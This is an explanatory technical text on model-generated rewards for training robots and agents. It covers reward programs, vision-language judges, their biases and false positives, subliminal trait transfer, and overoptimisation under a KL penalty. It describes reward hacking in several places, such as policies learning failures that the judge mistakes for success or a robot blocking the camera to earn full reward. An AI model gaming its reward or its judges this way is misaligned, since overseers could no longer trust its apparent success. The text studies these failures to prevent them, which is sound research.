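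A designer can also test a program before training by running it on invented episodes. An episode in which the agent stands beside the key for 200 steps would expose the flooding in the worked example within seconds. A designer can test a reward model the same way, but if the model fails, the designer can't fix it by editing a line of code.

A reward program can use only the variables that the interface provides. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that code may not capture every aspect of a reward, and their method assumes that other software has already located the objects. A program can reward a trot if it has data on foot contacts, but no obvious variable measures whether a robot "moves naturally". More information can also make the programs worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events from KeyCorridor, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five runs. The programs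 written with those descriptions tended to contain overly specific rules.

A model that writes a reward function as code must also anticipate what will matter. In NetHack, Llama 2 could judge any message that appeared in the data, whereas a program needs a rule that covers the message. This may be one reason why only preferences were useful in every setting when Klissarov and colleagues compared types of reward.

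Even in a well-documented environment, the instruction may leave something out. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a robot told to open a cabinet could pull either the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage the cabinet and the robot. If the program measures only how far the door has opened, both methods earn the same reward.

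## Rewards from images and video

A reward program for opening a cabinet needs the position of the door. A simulator supplies it, but a real robot often has only its cameras. A vision-language model can judge the camera images directly, so the designer only needs to write an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out".

The system typically puts a few frames from the video of an attempt in the model's prompt, along with the instruction and a question about the outcome. The model converts the frames into numbers, processes them alongside the words, and writes its answer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used five frames per attempt and asked for a single character, 1 for success or 0 for failure. On two simulated tasks, the trained robots did worse when the model saw the full video or also had to explain its answer. Using a model four times as large did not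 clearly improve the results.

### Four kinds of answer

| What the model provides | How it becomes a reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between an image and a text | The similarity is the reward | Misses small differences that decide success |
| A choice between two images | A reward model learns from many choices | Each task needs its own reward model |
| A success verdict | 1 or 0 at the end of an attempt | Partial progress earns nothing |
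| A progress score | A number for the attempt or for each frame | Failed attempts are hard to label |

VLM-RMs, a method from 2023, uses similarity. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. If v is the list for the camera image and w the list for the goal description, their similarity is

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

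which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. RL-VLM-F (2024) shows a vision-language model two images and asks which is closer to the goal. It then trains a reward model on the answers, as Motif does with game messages.

Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, that both methods help when the model can tell apart the states that matter, but struggle when these look alike. For example, a gripper touching a handle looks much like one holding it. Similarity scores can also vary widely for reasons unrelated to success. Gumbsch and colleagues tested a related method, RoboCLIP, which compares a robot's video with a demonstration. Its scores for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by up to a factor of a thousand.

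Newer systems mostly use models that take video of a whole attempt and output either a success label or a progress score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict success and others to predict progress, then used the predictions as rewards on three simulated tasks. Predicted progress worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but predicted success did much worse. The true signal is also binary, so the problem was inaccurate predictions rather than the binary format.

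### RoboReward: a score for each attempt

Most public robot recordings show successes, because people collect them for robots to imitate. A reward model also needs examples of failure, which Lee and colleagues made without filming anything new. They paired successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress towards "place pepper in the shelf" and none towards "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos off before the robot had finished.

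GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions and checked the resulting scores against a five-point scale:

- **1:** no relevant change
- **2:** a small change towards the goal
- **3:** good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet
- **4:** one minor requirement unmet
- **5:** every requirement met

The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts, including natural failures. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples and tested them on 2,831 others, which people had checked. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better:

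| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The artificial failures were essential. Without them, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

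The overall ranking probably overstates how well GPT-5 mini did. That model had filtered the artificial examples, so the test mostly contains cases where it had already agreed with the score. The human checkers also saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. All the general models compared date from 2025, so the results provide little evidence about newer ones.

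Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, made scoring mistakes that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot failed to grasp the drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but gave 2 to an attempt in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the toy above the towel.

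When Lee and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions of these videos, the model identified the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. It described the gripper closing around the handle in the failed attempt and left out the drawer opening in the successful one. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. But it gave these descriptions separately from its scores, so they don't prove how it arrived at the scores.

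### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

Many reward models learn progress from successful videos by assuming that it rises steadily. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the label

progress = t / T

so the middle frame counts as half done. This doesn't work for failures. If a robot carries a pen to a holder and then drops it, nobody can say exactly how much progress each frame shows. It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

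Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to do three things: estimate progress in each frame, detect success and choose the better of two videos. They built the pairs automatically, so they needed no new human judgements:

- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task
- a video that fits the instruction and one of a different task
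- a normal video and one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

Robometer's training data contained more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Once trained, it needs only one video to estimate progress and predict success for every frame.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also measured how closely its scores rose with time during successful attempts.

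| Training | Ranking of attempts | Rise during successes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only, without failures | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Together, comparisons and failed attempts doubled the ranking score, mostly because of the comparisons, but hardly changed the other measure. That measure is a poor test of a reward model because a model could do well on it by giving later frames higher scores, whatever the robot did.

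On the same ranking test, RoboReward scored 0.50 with 4 billion parameters and 0.47 with 8 billion. Robometer scored 0.55 when the researchers trained it on RoboReward's data, so its lead came partly from the larger data set. Each team's model came first on that team's own test. GPT-5 mini came second on RoboReward's benchmark but scored only 0.19 on the ranking test, though the two teams used different prompts, and Liang and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the frames in shuffled order.

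Robometer also produced better policies on a real robot arm. With its rewards, success rose from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With the smaller RoboReward model, the results were 55% and 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two models on the simple task is six trials. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had moved the wrong object. Its score also determined when an attempt ended, so these mistakes ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

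A model trained specifically to provide rewards can still fail in a new setting. Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward on simulated tasks and got no useful policies, even after changing how they converted its scores into rewards. They suspect that the model transferred poorly to simulated images because it had learned from real recordings.

### Why false positives do more damage in training

A false positive is a failure that the model accepts as a success. When the task is to open a drawer, RoboReward's benchmark counts the same error for scoring a closed drawer 5 instead of 1 as for scoring an open drawer 1 instead of 5. These mistakes affect training differently, because the false positive rewards the wrong behaviour and the other withholds a reward from the right behaviour.

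False positives are especially harmful early on, when real successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts. A model that rewards every success but also 5% of failures gives about 60 rewards, about 50 of them for failures. The robot then mostly learns to fail in ways that look like success. A model that rewards only 15% of successes and no failures gives one or two rewards, so the robot learns slowly but only from real successes.

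Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. They used Qwen3-VL to check for success after every step and based the reward on its output. The model often classified the task as complete as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

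On clips from demonstrations, the model had accepted as finished 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of those showing a finished one. An unfinished assembly was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. The researchers rewarded every step in this experiment to make the problem easy to see. In their other experiments, the robot got one reward at the end of each attempt.

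### Repairing the prompt from demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instruction before training began, without changing the model. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations, usually three, in which a person has marked the frames where the task is complete:

1. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time. Most clips therefore show an unfinished task.
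2. The model judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. A second model sees a demonstration, the error rates and some of the misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the process 100 times.

The score heavily favours avoiding false positives:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

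An instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, the same as one that makes it recognise every success but accept 1% of unfinished clips (0.99 + 0.01). The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that never gives a reward, so the researchers ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

The new instruction for Assemble-Nut told the model to check that the nut was fully seated on the peg with no visible gap. The table shows how the model's judgements changed on three tasks:

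| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures may be too favourable because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used. The trained policies are a better test, and their success rate rose by up to 40 percentage points on the simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the repaired instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success check. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction.

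Some of the instructions describe the task wrongly. One calls a blue stick red, and another requires a closed box to hang above the table, although the task was only to close the box. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such descriptions may match how the model perceives the scene. The descriptions may also come from accidental features of a few demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if the visual conditions change. A person reading the instruction can spot an invented requirement but can't tell from the wording whether the model's judgements depend on it.

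### Accepting only confident verdicts

A designer can also reduce false positives by requiring the model to be confident in a "yes" answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes an answer, and it will normally answer "yes" whether that word has a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8.

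They used the rule to select training examples for a robot arm with tasks such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. A video-generating network, called a world model, predicted what the robot's actions would lead to. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on the robot's real attempts judged the generated videos, and the policy learned to imitate those it accepted. The researchers compared the ordinary answer with the stricter rule on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

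| | Answer is "yes" | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, out of 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Failures accepted, out of 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 25 | 26 |
| Share of accepted attempts that failed | 35% | 17% |

The strict rule halved the share of failures among the examples the robot would imitate. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the two rules would score almost equally on a benchmark that counts correct answers. The sample is small, with 2 failures among 12 accepted attempts, so the 95% interval for the true share of failures runs from about 2% to 48%.

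The strict rule also rejected 12 of the 22 successes, up from 7. A world model can partly make up for this by generating more videos, but on a real robot every rejected success wastes an attempt. Even in VLAW, cutting the generated attempts from 500 to 250 lowered success on the hardest task, drawing a circle. The rejected successes may also be the unusual or hard-to-see ones, in which case the policy would learn from a narrower range of behaviour.

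After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution is unclear.

A threshold also can't help when the video itself is wrong, because even a perfect judge would accept a clip that falsely shows success. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the world model showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data reduced this to 1 in 20.

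### Where this feedback helps

Dong and colleagues find that a model's judgements can work as a training signal when the camera images show success or progress, but that evidence from real robots is limited to a few tasks. Their survey mainly covers general-purpose models and leaves out dedicated reward models such as RoboReward.

In one system, a robot policy learns inside a generated video world from five demonstrations per task. Rewards from a general vision-language model helped little and could make learning worse on harder tasks. The feedback became useful after the researchers trained a reward component on labelled attempts by experts and the policy. RoboReward, Robometer and VLAW also improved on general models by training on robot attempts with known outcomes.

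Imperfect judgements can still help. In SOAR, another system in the survey, a general model chose tasks for five robots and judged the results. Only 63% of the attempts it accepted were real successes, but retraining on the accepted attempts improved the policy. As in VLAW, the robots imitated these attempts instead of searching for behaviour that earned the highest reward. This probably made the errors less harmful than in Assemble-Nut, because a false positive added a bad example but did not reward the policy for finding more.

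## How far model judgements match human ones, and which biases they carry

In SOAR, the robots improved even though more than a third of the attempts the model accepted were failures. Whether a designer can tolerate a feedback model's errors depends on how often they occur and whether they tend in the same direction. Researchers usually measure both by comparing the model's judgements with people's, which are also imperfect.

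### Why replace people?

The main reason to use a language model's labels instead of human ones is cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the model's labels were more than ten times cheaper. Another reason is speed, since one person working at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need 400 to 700 hours to label Motif's 500,000 pairs.

Judging some behaviour also requires far more than a two-second clip. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, runs can last hundreds of steps. Whether a step makes progress depends on the steps before it, so a judge has to follow the whole path, not just look at the result.

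### Training on AI labels and on human labels

Lee and colleagues directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They took datasets of paired texts that people had already labelled and had Google's PaLM 2 L label the same kind of pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a much smaller language model, and had people evaluate the results.

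| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers | Rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In head-to-head comparisons on the first two tasks, people liked both kinds of model equally, even though the reward models trained on human labels predicted new human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, and 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness). Training on both kinds of labels together did not improve on human labels alone.

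These are text tasks in which the model gives a single answer. The experiment does not show whether the two kinds of feedback would also be interchangeable for an agent that takes hundreds of steps and can reach situations that neither set of labels covers.

### How often models and people agree

With its best prompt, PaLM 2 L chose the same summary as the human labeller in 78% of the pairs tested, all of which were pairs where the labeller had been very confident. People agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in that data set, but the model's pairs were probably easier, so the comparison may overstate how well it matches human judgement. Two smaller versions of PaLM 2 reached 73.8% and 62.7%.

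Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If an agent fails in 90% of its attempts, a judge that always answers "failure" will agree with a person 90% of the time. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

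Recent studies of agents report very different levels of agreement between model and human judgements. The judge in *iPrefBench* (2026) checks phone agents' runs against a list of specific criteria. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a model marked acts of deception in the logs of a game with a hidden imposter. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to label what an agent was doing at each step, such as planning or retrieving information.

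| Study | What the judge decides | Model and human κ | Human and human κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Whether a run meets a criterion | 0.89 | No overlap between annotators |
| *Lies We Can See* | Which kinds of deception occur | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | What kind of activity a step is | 0.11 to 0.43 for four kinds | Only one annotator |

Agreement is highest where the question is most specific. The wording of the question may not explain the whole difference, though, because the studies also used different models and data, and the last covers only 56 steps. A low κ could mean that the judge is poor or that people would disagree on the question too, and the two can't be distinguished without a second annotator.

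*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test on agents. Nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had completed their tasks in 931 runs, with two to four students on each run. They agreed on 88.4% of judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Thirty LLM judges, made by pairing six judging methods with five models, matched the students' final labels in 76.4 to 90.9% of runs.

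The human figure of 88.4% is how often two annotators agreed, so it can't be compared directly with the best judge's higher score. If annotators err independently and equally often, that level of agreement means each is right about 94% of the time. By that estimate, the best judge was still slightly worse than one careful person. The judge models date from 2025, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

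Human labels can be doubtful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of answers that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of pairs, the model scored the answer people had rejected higher. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a separate labeller, agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people had both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ambiguous human labels. However, agreement between two models doesn't by itself rule out a shared bias.

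### Random error and systematic bias

An agreement figure doesn't show whether more labels would help. Suppose a feedback model compares a careful behaviour with a careless one and picks the wrong one at random 20% of the time. A majority vote of five labels is then right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 more than 99.9%. A reward model trained on many such labels therefore ranks the two behaviours correctly.

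Now suppose another model makes no random errors but always prefers the behaviour with the longer description. If the worse behaviour has the longer description in 20% of pairs, this model is also right 80% of the time, but all 25 labels are wrong in those pairs. With a milder bias, the majority gets closer to always being wrong as labels are added. If the model picks the worse behaviour in such a pair 60% of the time, the majority is wrong in 60% of cases with one label and in about 85% with 25.

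*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that a model does. Collecting more labels gives a better estimate of the model's probability but doesn't change how far it is from the human probability.

Much of the error in real judges seems impossible to remove by repeating the judgement. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 reason through each comparison several times and averaged its answers, its agreement with people fell. Wang and colleagues used their simplest judge to assess 100 phone-agent runs three times each. The verdict changed on six runs with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash, although each model was wrong on about 9% of the full set.

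Different prompts for the same model also tend to misjudge the same runs. With GPT-5-mini, 48 of the 931 runs were misjudged by at least four of the five judging methods taken from earlier benchmarks. Given the methods' error rates, about three such runs would be expected if their mistakes were independent. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such runs, and about four would be expected. Some of these runs may have been hard to judge, which would produce shared mistakes without a bias, but a majority vote among the methods would still get them wrong.

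The two models mostly erred in opposite directions. Of GPT-5-mini's 48 shared errors, 30 were successful runs it rejected. Of Qwen's 78, 71 were failed runs it accepted, often because it missed a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park. Only 22 runs appear in both sets of errors.

On 128 phone-agent runs, the judge in *iOSWorld* (2026) was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. These errors roughly balance, so its estimate of the overall success rate may be about right. But a judge that is always too lenient on one kind of task and too strict on another can produce the same totals, and an agent trained on its verdicts would learn the wrong thing on both kinds of task.

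### Order, length and style

The order in which a model sees two options can affect which one it chooses. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest version chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the summary shown first. The smallest did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the summary shown second.

One way to correct for order bias is to ask the model about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, which doubles the number of calls. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.6. When pairs appear in random order, order bias behaves much like random error, because each behaviour comes first about half the time. It becomes a systematic bias if the order depends on the behaviours being compared, for example if a program always puts the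 agent's newer attempt second.

Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer may be better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels, so the two kinds of feedback encouraged length about equally.

To estimate how much length had influenced the human evaluators, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the evaluators' choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then calculated the result for equal lengths. The share of people preferring the new summaries fell from 71% to 59% for the model trained on AI labels and from 73% to 61% for the one trained on human labels. More than half of each model's lead over an even split was associated with length. The researchers call the correction imperfect and suggest adding a training objective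 that keeps lengths similar.

Revel and colleagues similarly measured style by having GPT-4 Turbo label texts for 19 features, then using a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward. With the other features held equal, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone also increased the risk that the reward model would contradict the human choice. Designers can test a reward model with such rewrites, since changing the tone but not the content shouldn't reverse a preference.

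The bias towards eloquence did not come from these human labels, which had reduced its effect from 1.40 points. Wang and colleagues list wordiness, flattery, exaggerated politeness and formatting among the surface features that policies learn to amplify, in their survey of reward hacking. A robot or a NetHack agent writes no prose, so these biases can affect its reward only if a captioning program or another model describes its behaviour in words of varying length and tone.

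### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour text from models related to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that evaluated student models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Each judge favoured its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and was hardest to detect on subjective questions.

The phone-agent study tested whether judge models are more lenient towards agents run by the same model. Two of its judges, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had also controlled agents. Wang and colleagues compared how often each of these judges accepted its own agent's failures with how often it accepted other agents' failures. They then subtracted the same difference as measured with the other four judge models, because some agents' failures are harder to notice.

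Across all methods, Qwen accepted its own agent's failures 8.8 percentage points less often than this comparison would predict. GPT-5-mini accepted its own agent's failures 2.1 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini was 11 points more lenient towards its own agent, but this result is borderline and based on 56 failed runs. Self-preference may be weaker here because screenshots of an app contain little of the agent's own writing. A designer can reduce the risk by using a judge from another model family, though that judge will have its own biases.

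### The wording of the prompt

Lee and colleagues compared 11 prompts for judging summaries. Agreement with people was lowest, at 69.8%, when the prompt had detailed instructions and eight worked examples. It was highest, at 78.0%, when the prompt had the same instructions, no examples and a request to reason first. Examples raised agreement on harmlessness but lowered it on summaries and helpfulness, so the best prompt depended on the task.

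For phone agents, the choice of judging method made a larger difference. GPT-5-mini judged 76.4% of runs correctly with one method and 90.8% with another, though the methods differed in the evidence they gave the model as well as in wording. With one method that split each task into necessary sub-goals and required all of them, GPT-5-mini missed more than a third of the real successes. Requiring only 80% of the sub-goals raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%.

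The usual correction is to test several prompts on a small set of human labels and keep the one that agrees with them best. But higher agreement with humans at one stage doesn't always lead to a better final model. A reward model trained on labels from Lee and colleagues' basic prompt matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. Yet people preferred the model produced by reinforcement learning with the detailed prompt's labels. Rewording the prompt can also change how an agent earns its reward, as it did with Motif (see the next section).

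### Traits that nobody selected

An agent trained on a model's judgements takes on that model's preferences, including ones the designer did not ask for. In Motif, for example, Llama 2 showed a preference for weapons and armour, which a person could have found by reading the most highly rewarded messages.

A model may pass some traits to another model through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In the original experiments on subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), a language model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them.

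In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's labels alone can pass its bias to another model. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge with the same weights was instructed to love a certain animal, and it scored each sequence by how much this instruction raised the sequence's probability. The researchers then trained the neutral model to prefer the highest-scoring sequence to the lowest. The model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control, and fell by 7.9 points when they reversed the labels. The effect varied between animals, and a second round of training strengthened it in some cases.

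That procedure isolates the bias by subtracting a neutral score, which ordinary training doesn't do. In October, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a more usual set-up with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and its reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it. The researchers trained pairs of students that differed only in which animal their judge preferred.

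The trait reached the student in 17 of 48 settings. With invented words, each judge gave slightly higher scores to lists that shared letters with its animal's name. Making those lists more likely also shifted the student towards the animal, probably because judge and student had the same underlying weights. To test the cause, the researchers split the reward into two parts:

reward = average of the two judges' scores + α × half the difference between them

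With α at 1, this is the judge's ordinary score. With α at 0, both students receive the same reward. The transfer then disappeared in both settings tested, although the students changed just as much in other ways.

The effects were small. In the 17 settings, the relative probability of the two animal names differed between paired students by about 2 to 18%, and the students' answers rarely changed. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers shifted one student's choices about its own manner by up to one percentage point. When the judge was larger or came from another model family, the researchers detected no transfer in any individual setting.

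The original effect may also depend heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's numbers with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. The figure was 19.9% when the test used a different system prompt from the training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. These students imitated a teacher's text, so the result doesn't settle whether transfer through a judge's scores has the same limits.

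All four of these studies used text, whereas *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested actions. A teacher agent that preferred one unsafe action completed safe tasks that didn't call for it, and the researchers removed records containing suspicious words. A student trained on the remaining records still picked up the preference. But this student also imitated its teacher, and received no scores from a judge.

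Hidden transfer of traits therefore seems most relevant to language-model agents whose judge is a version of the same model. Motif's policy learned to play from scratch and shares no weights with its judge, Llama 2, so it is very unlikely to inherit traits this way. It can still learn every preference that the reward directly reflects.

### What the judge cannot see

Other mistakes come from the input and would remain even if the model had no bias. If two behaviours produce the same caption, any reward calculated from that caption is the same for both, so a better model or more labels won't help distinguish them.

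Missing evidence explains many of GPT-5-mini's 48 shared failures on phone tasks. In 12, the judges relied too much on the last screen and missed evidence from earlier in the run. In seven more, the agent had changed something that the screenshots didn't show. Giving the simplest judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

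More screenshots can make a model's judgements less accurate when the total number of pixels is fixed. GPT-5-mini was right in 90.8% of runs with 48 screenshots and in 86.7% with 192 smaller ones. A written record can also work well if it includes the right events. GPT-5-mini was right in 88.2% of runs when working mainly from a text list of actions and screen contents, compared with 83.8% from the final screenshot alone.

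Comparing a model's judgements with people's reveals such gaps only if the people can see more than the model. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, three experts had the same information as the judge. This tests judgement fairly, but if the record omits a side effect, the experts and the model will both miss it and agree. The annotators in the phone study could watch a video of each run and inspect every step, so their labels could expose what a judge missed when it saw only a single screenshot.

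Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human raters have similar faults. People rewarded the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, they seem to favour longer summaries, and they disagree with each other in every study here that measured agreement. If a model matches human labels as well as another person would, it is a reasonable substitute for one rater.

A model is a weaker substitute for a group of raters. People make partly different mistakes, which cancel out when a designer combines their labels, whereas one model repeats the same mistakes across the whole data set. Lee and colleagues still recommend human experts, trained to label carefully under strict policies, as the gold standard for high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

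## What training does to errors in the reward

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, including any failures that the feedback model mistakes for successes. If the feedback model misjudges one attempt in ten, the trained agent can therefore fail much more often than one time in ten, although some errors in judgement have no effect on its behaviour.

### The KL penalty

When designers train a language model on a proxy reward, they often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting behaviour. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, write the training objective as

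average reward − β × KL divergence

The penalty weight β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of

ln(new frequency / old frequency)

over the outcomes that the trained policy produces, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

At the best compromise, the reward minus β times this logarithm is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the policy could gain by producing one outcome slightly more often and another slightly less. Solving for the new frequency gives

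new frequency = old frequency × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the frequencies add up to 100%. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, start from this formula to study what happens when the reward itself contains errors.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a box. Before training, it succeeds in 15% of attempts, puts the wrong object in the box in 15%, and fails in some other way in 70%. The feedback model gives these outcomes average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With β at 0.1, success gets a weight of 0.15 × e⁸, or about 447. The wrong object gets 0.15 × e⁷, about 164, and the other failures get 0.70 × e², about 5. Dividing each by their sum gives the fourth row of the table:

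| Penalty weight β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures become more than twice as common before they decline, although success always scores higher. They increase at first because they score far above the robot's average, so both they and successes replace other failures. The 0.1 difference in score between success and a wrong-object failure matters only once the penalty is weak. A designer who tracks the success rate sees steady improvement, but at a penalty weight of 0.1, nearly all the remaining failures are ones that the feedback model scores almost the same as success.

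Now suppose the feedback model gives the wrong object 0.9 instead of 0.7:

| Penalty weight β | Average score | Success | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 28% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 35% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 12% | 88% |

The average score keeps rising, while real success first improves and then falls below its starting level. Researchers call this overoptimisation. When the reward is flawed, a stronger penalty or a shorter training run can give a better policy, but the designer needs ground truth to find where success starts to fall.

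### Why a low average error is not enough

Researchers usually test a reward model on the kind of behaviour the policy shows before training. Higuchi and colleagues point out that a small prediction error on that data doesn't by itself guarantee a good policy, because the exponential in the formula magnifies errors where the reward is high.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 15% of attempts, and in one attempt out of a thousand its arm blocks the camera's view of the box. The feedback model correctly scores successes 0.8 and ordinary failures 0.2, but it scores the blocked view 1.0 instead of 0.2. The average error over all attempts is only 0.0008. After training with β at 0.05, the robot blocks the camera in 27% of attempts, and with β at 0.02 it does so in 99%. At the lower value, the policy's regret, meaning the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is almost as large as it could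 be.

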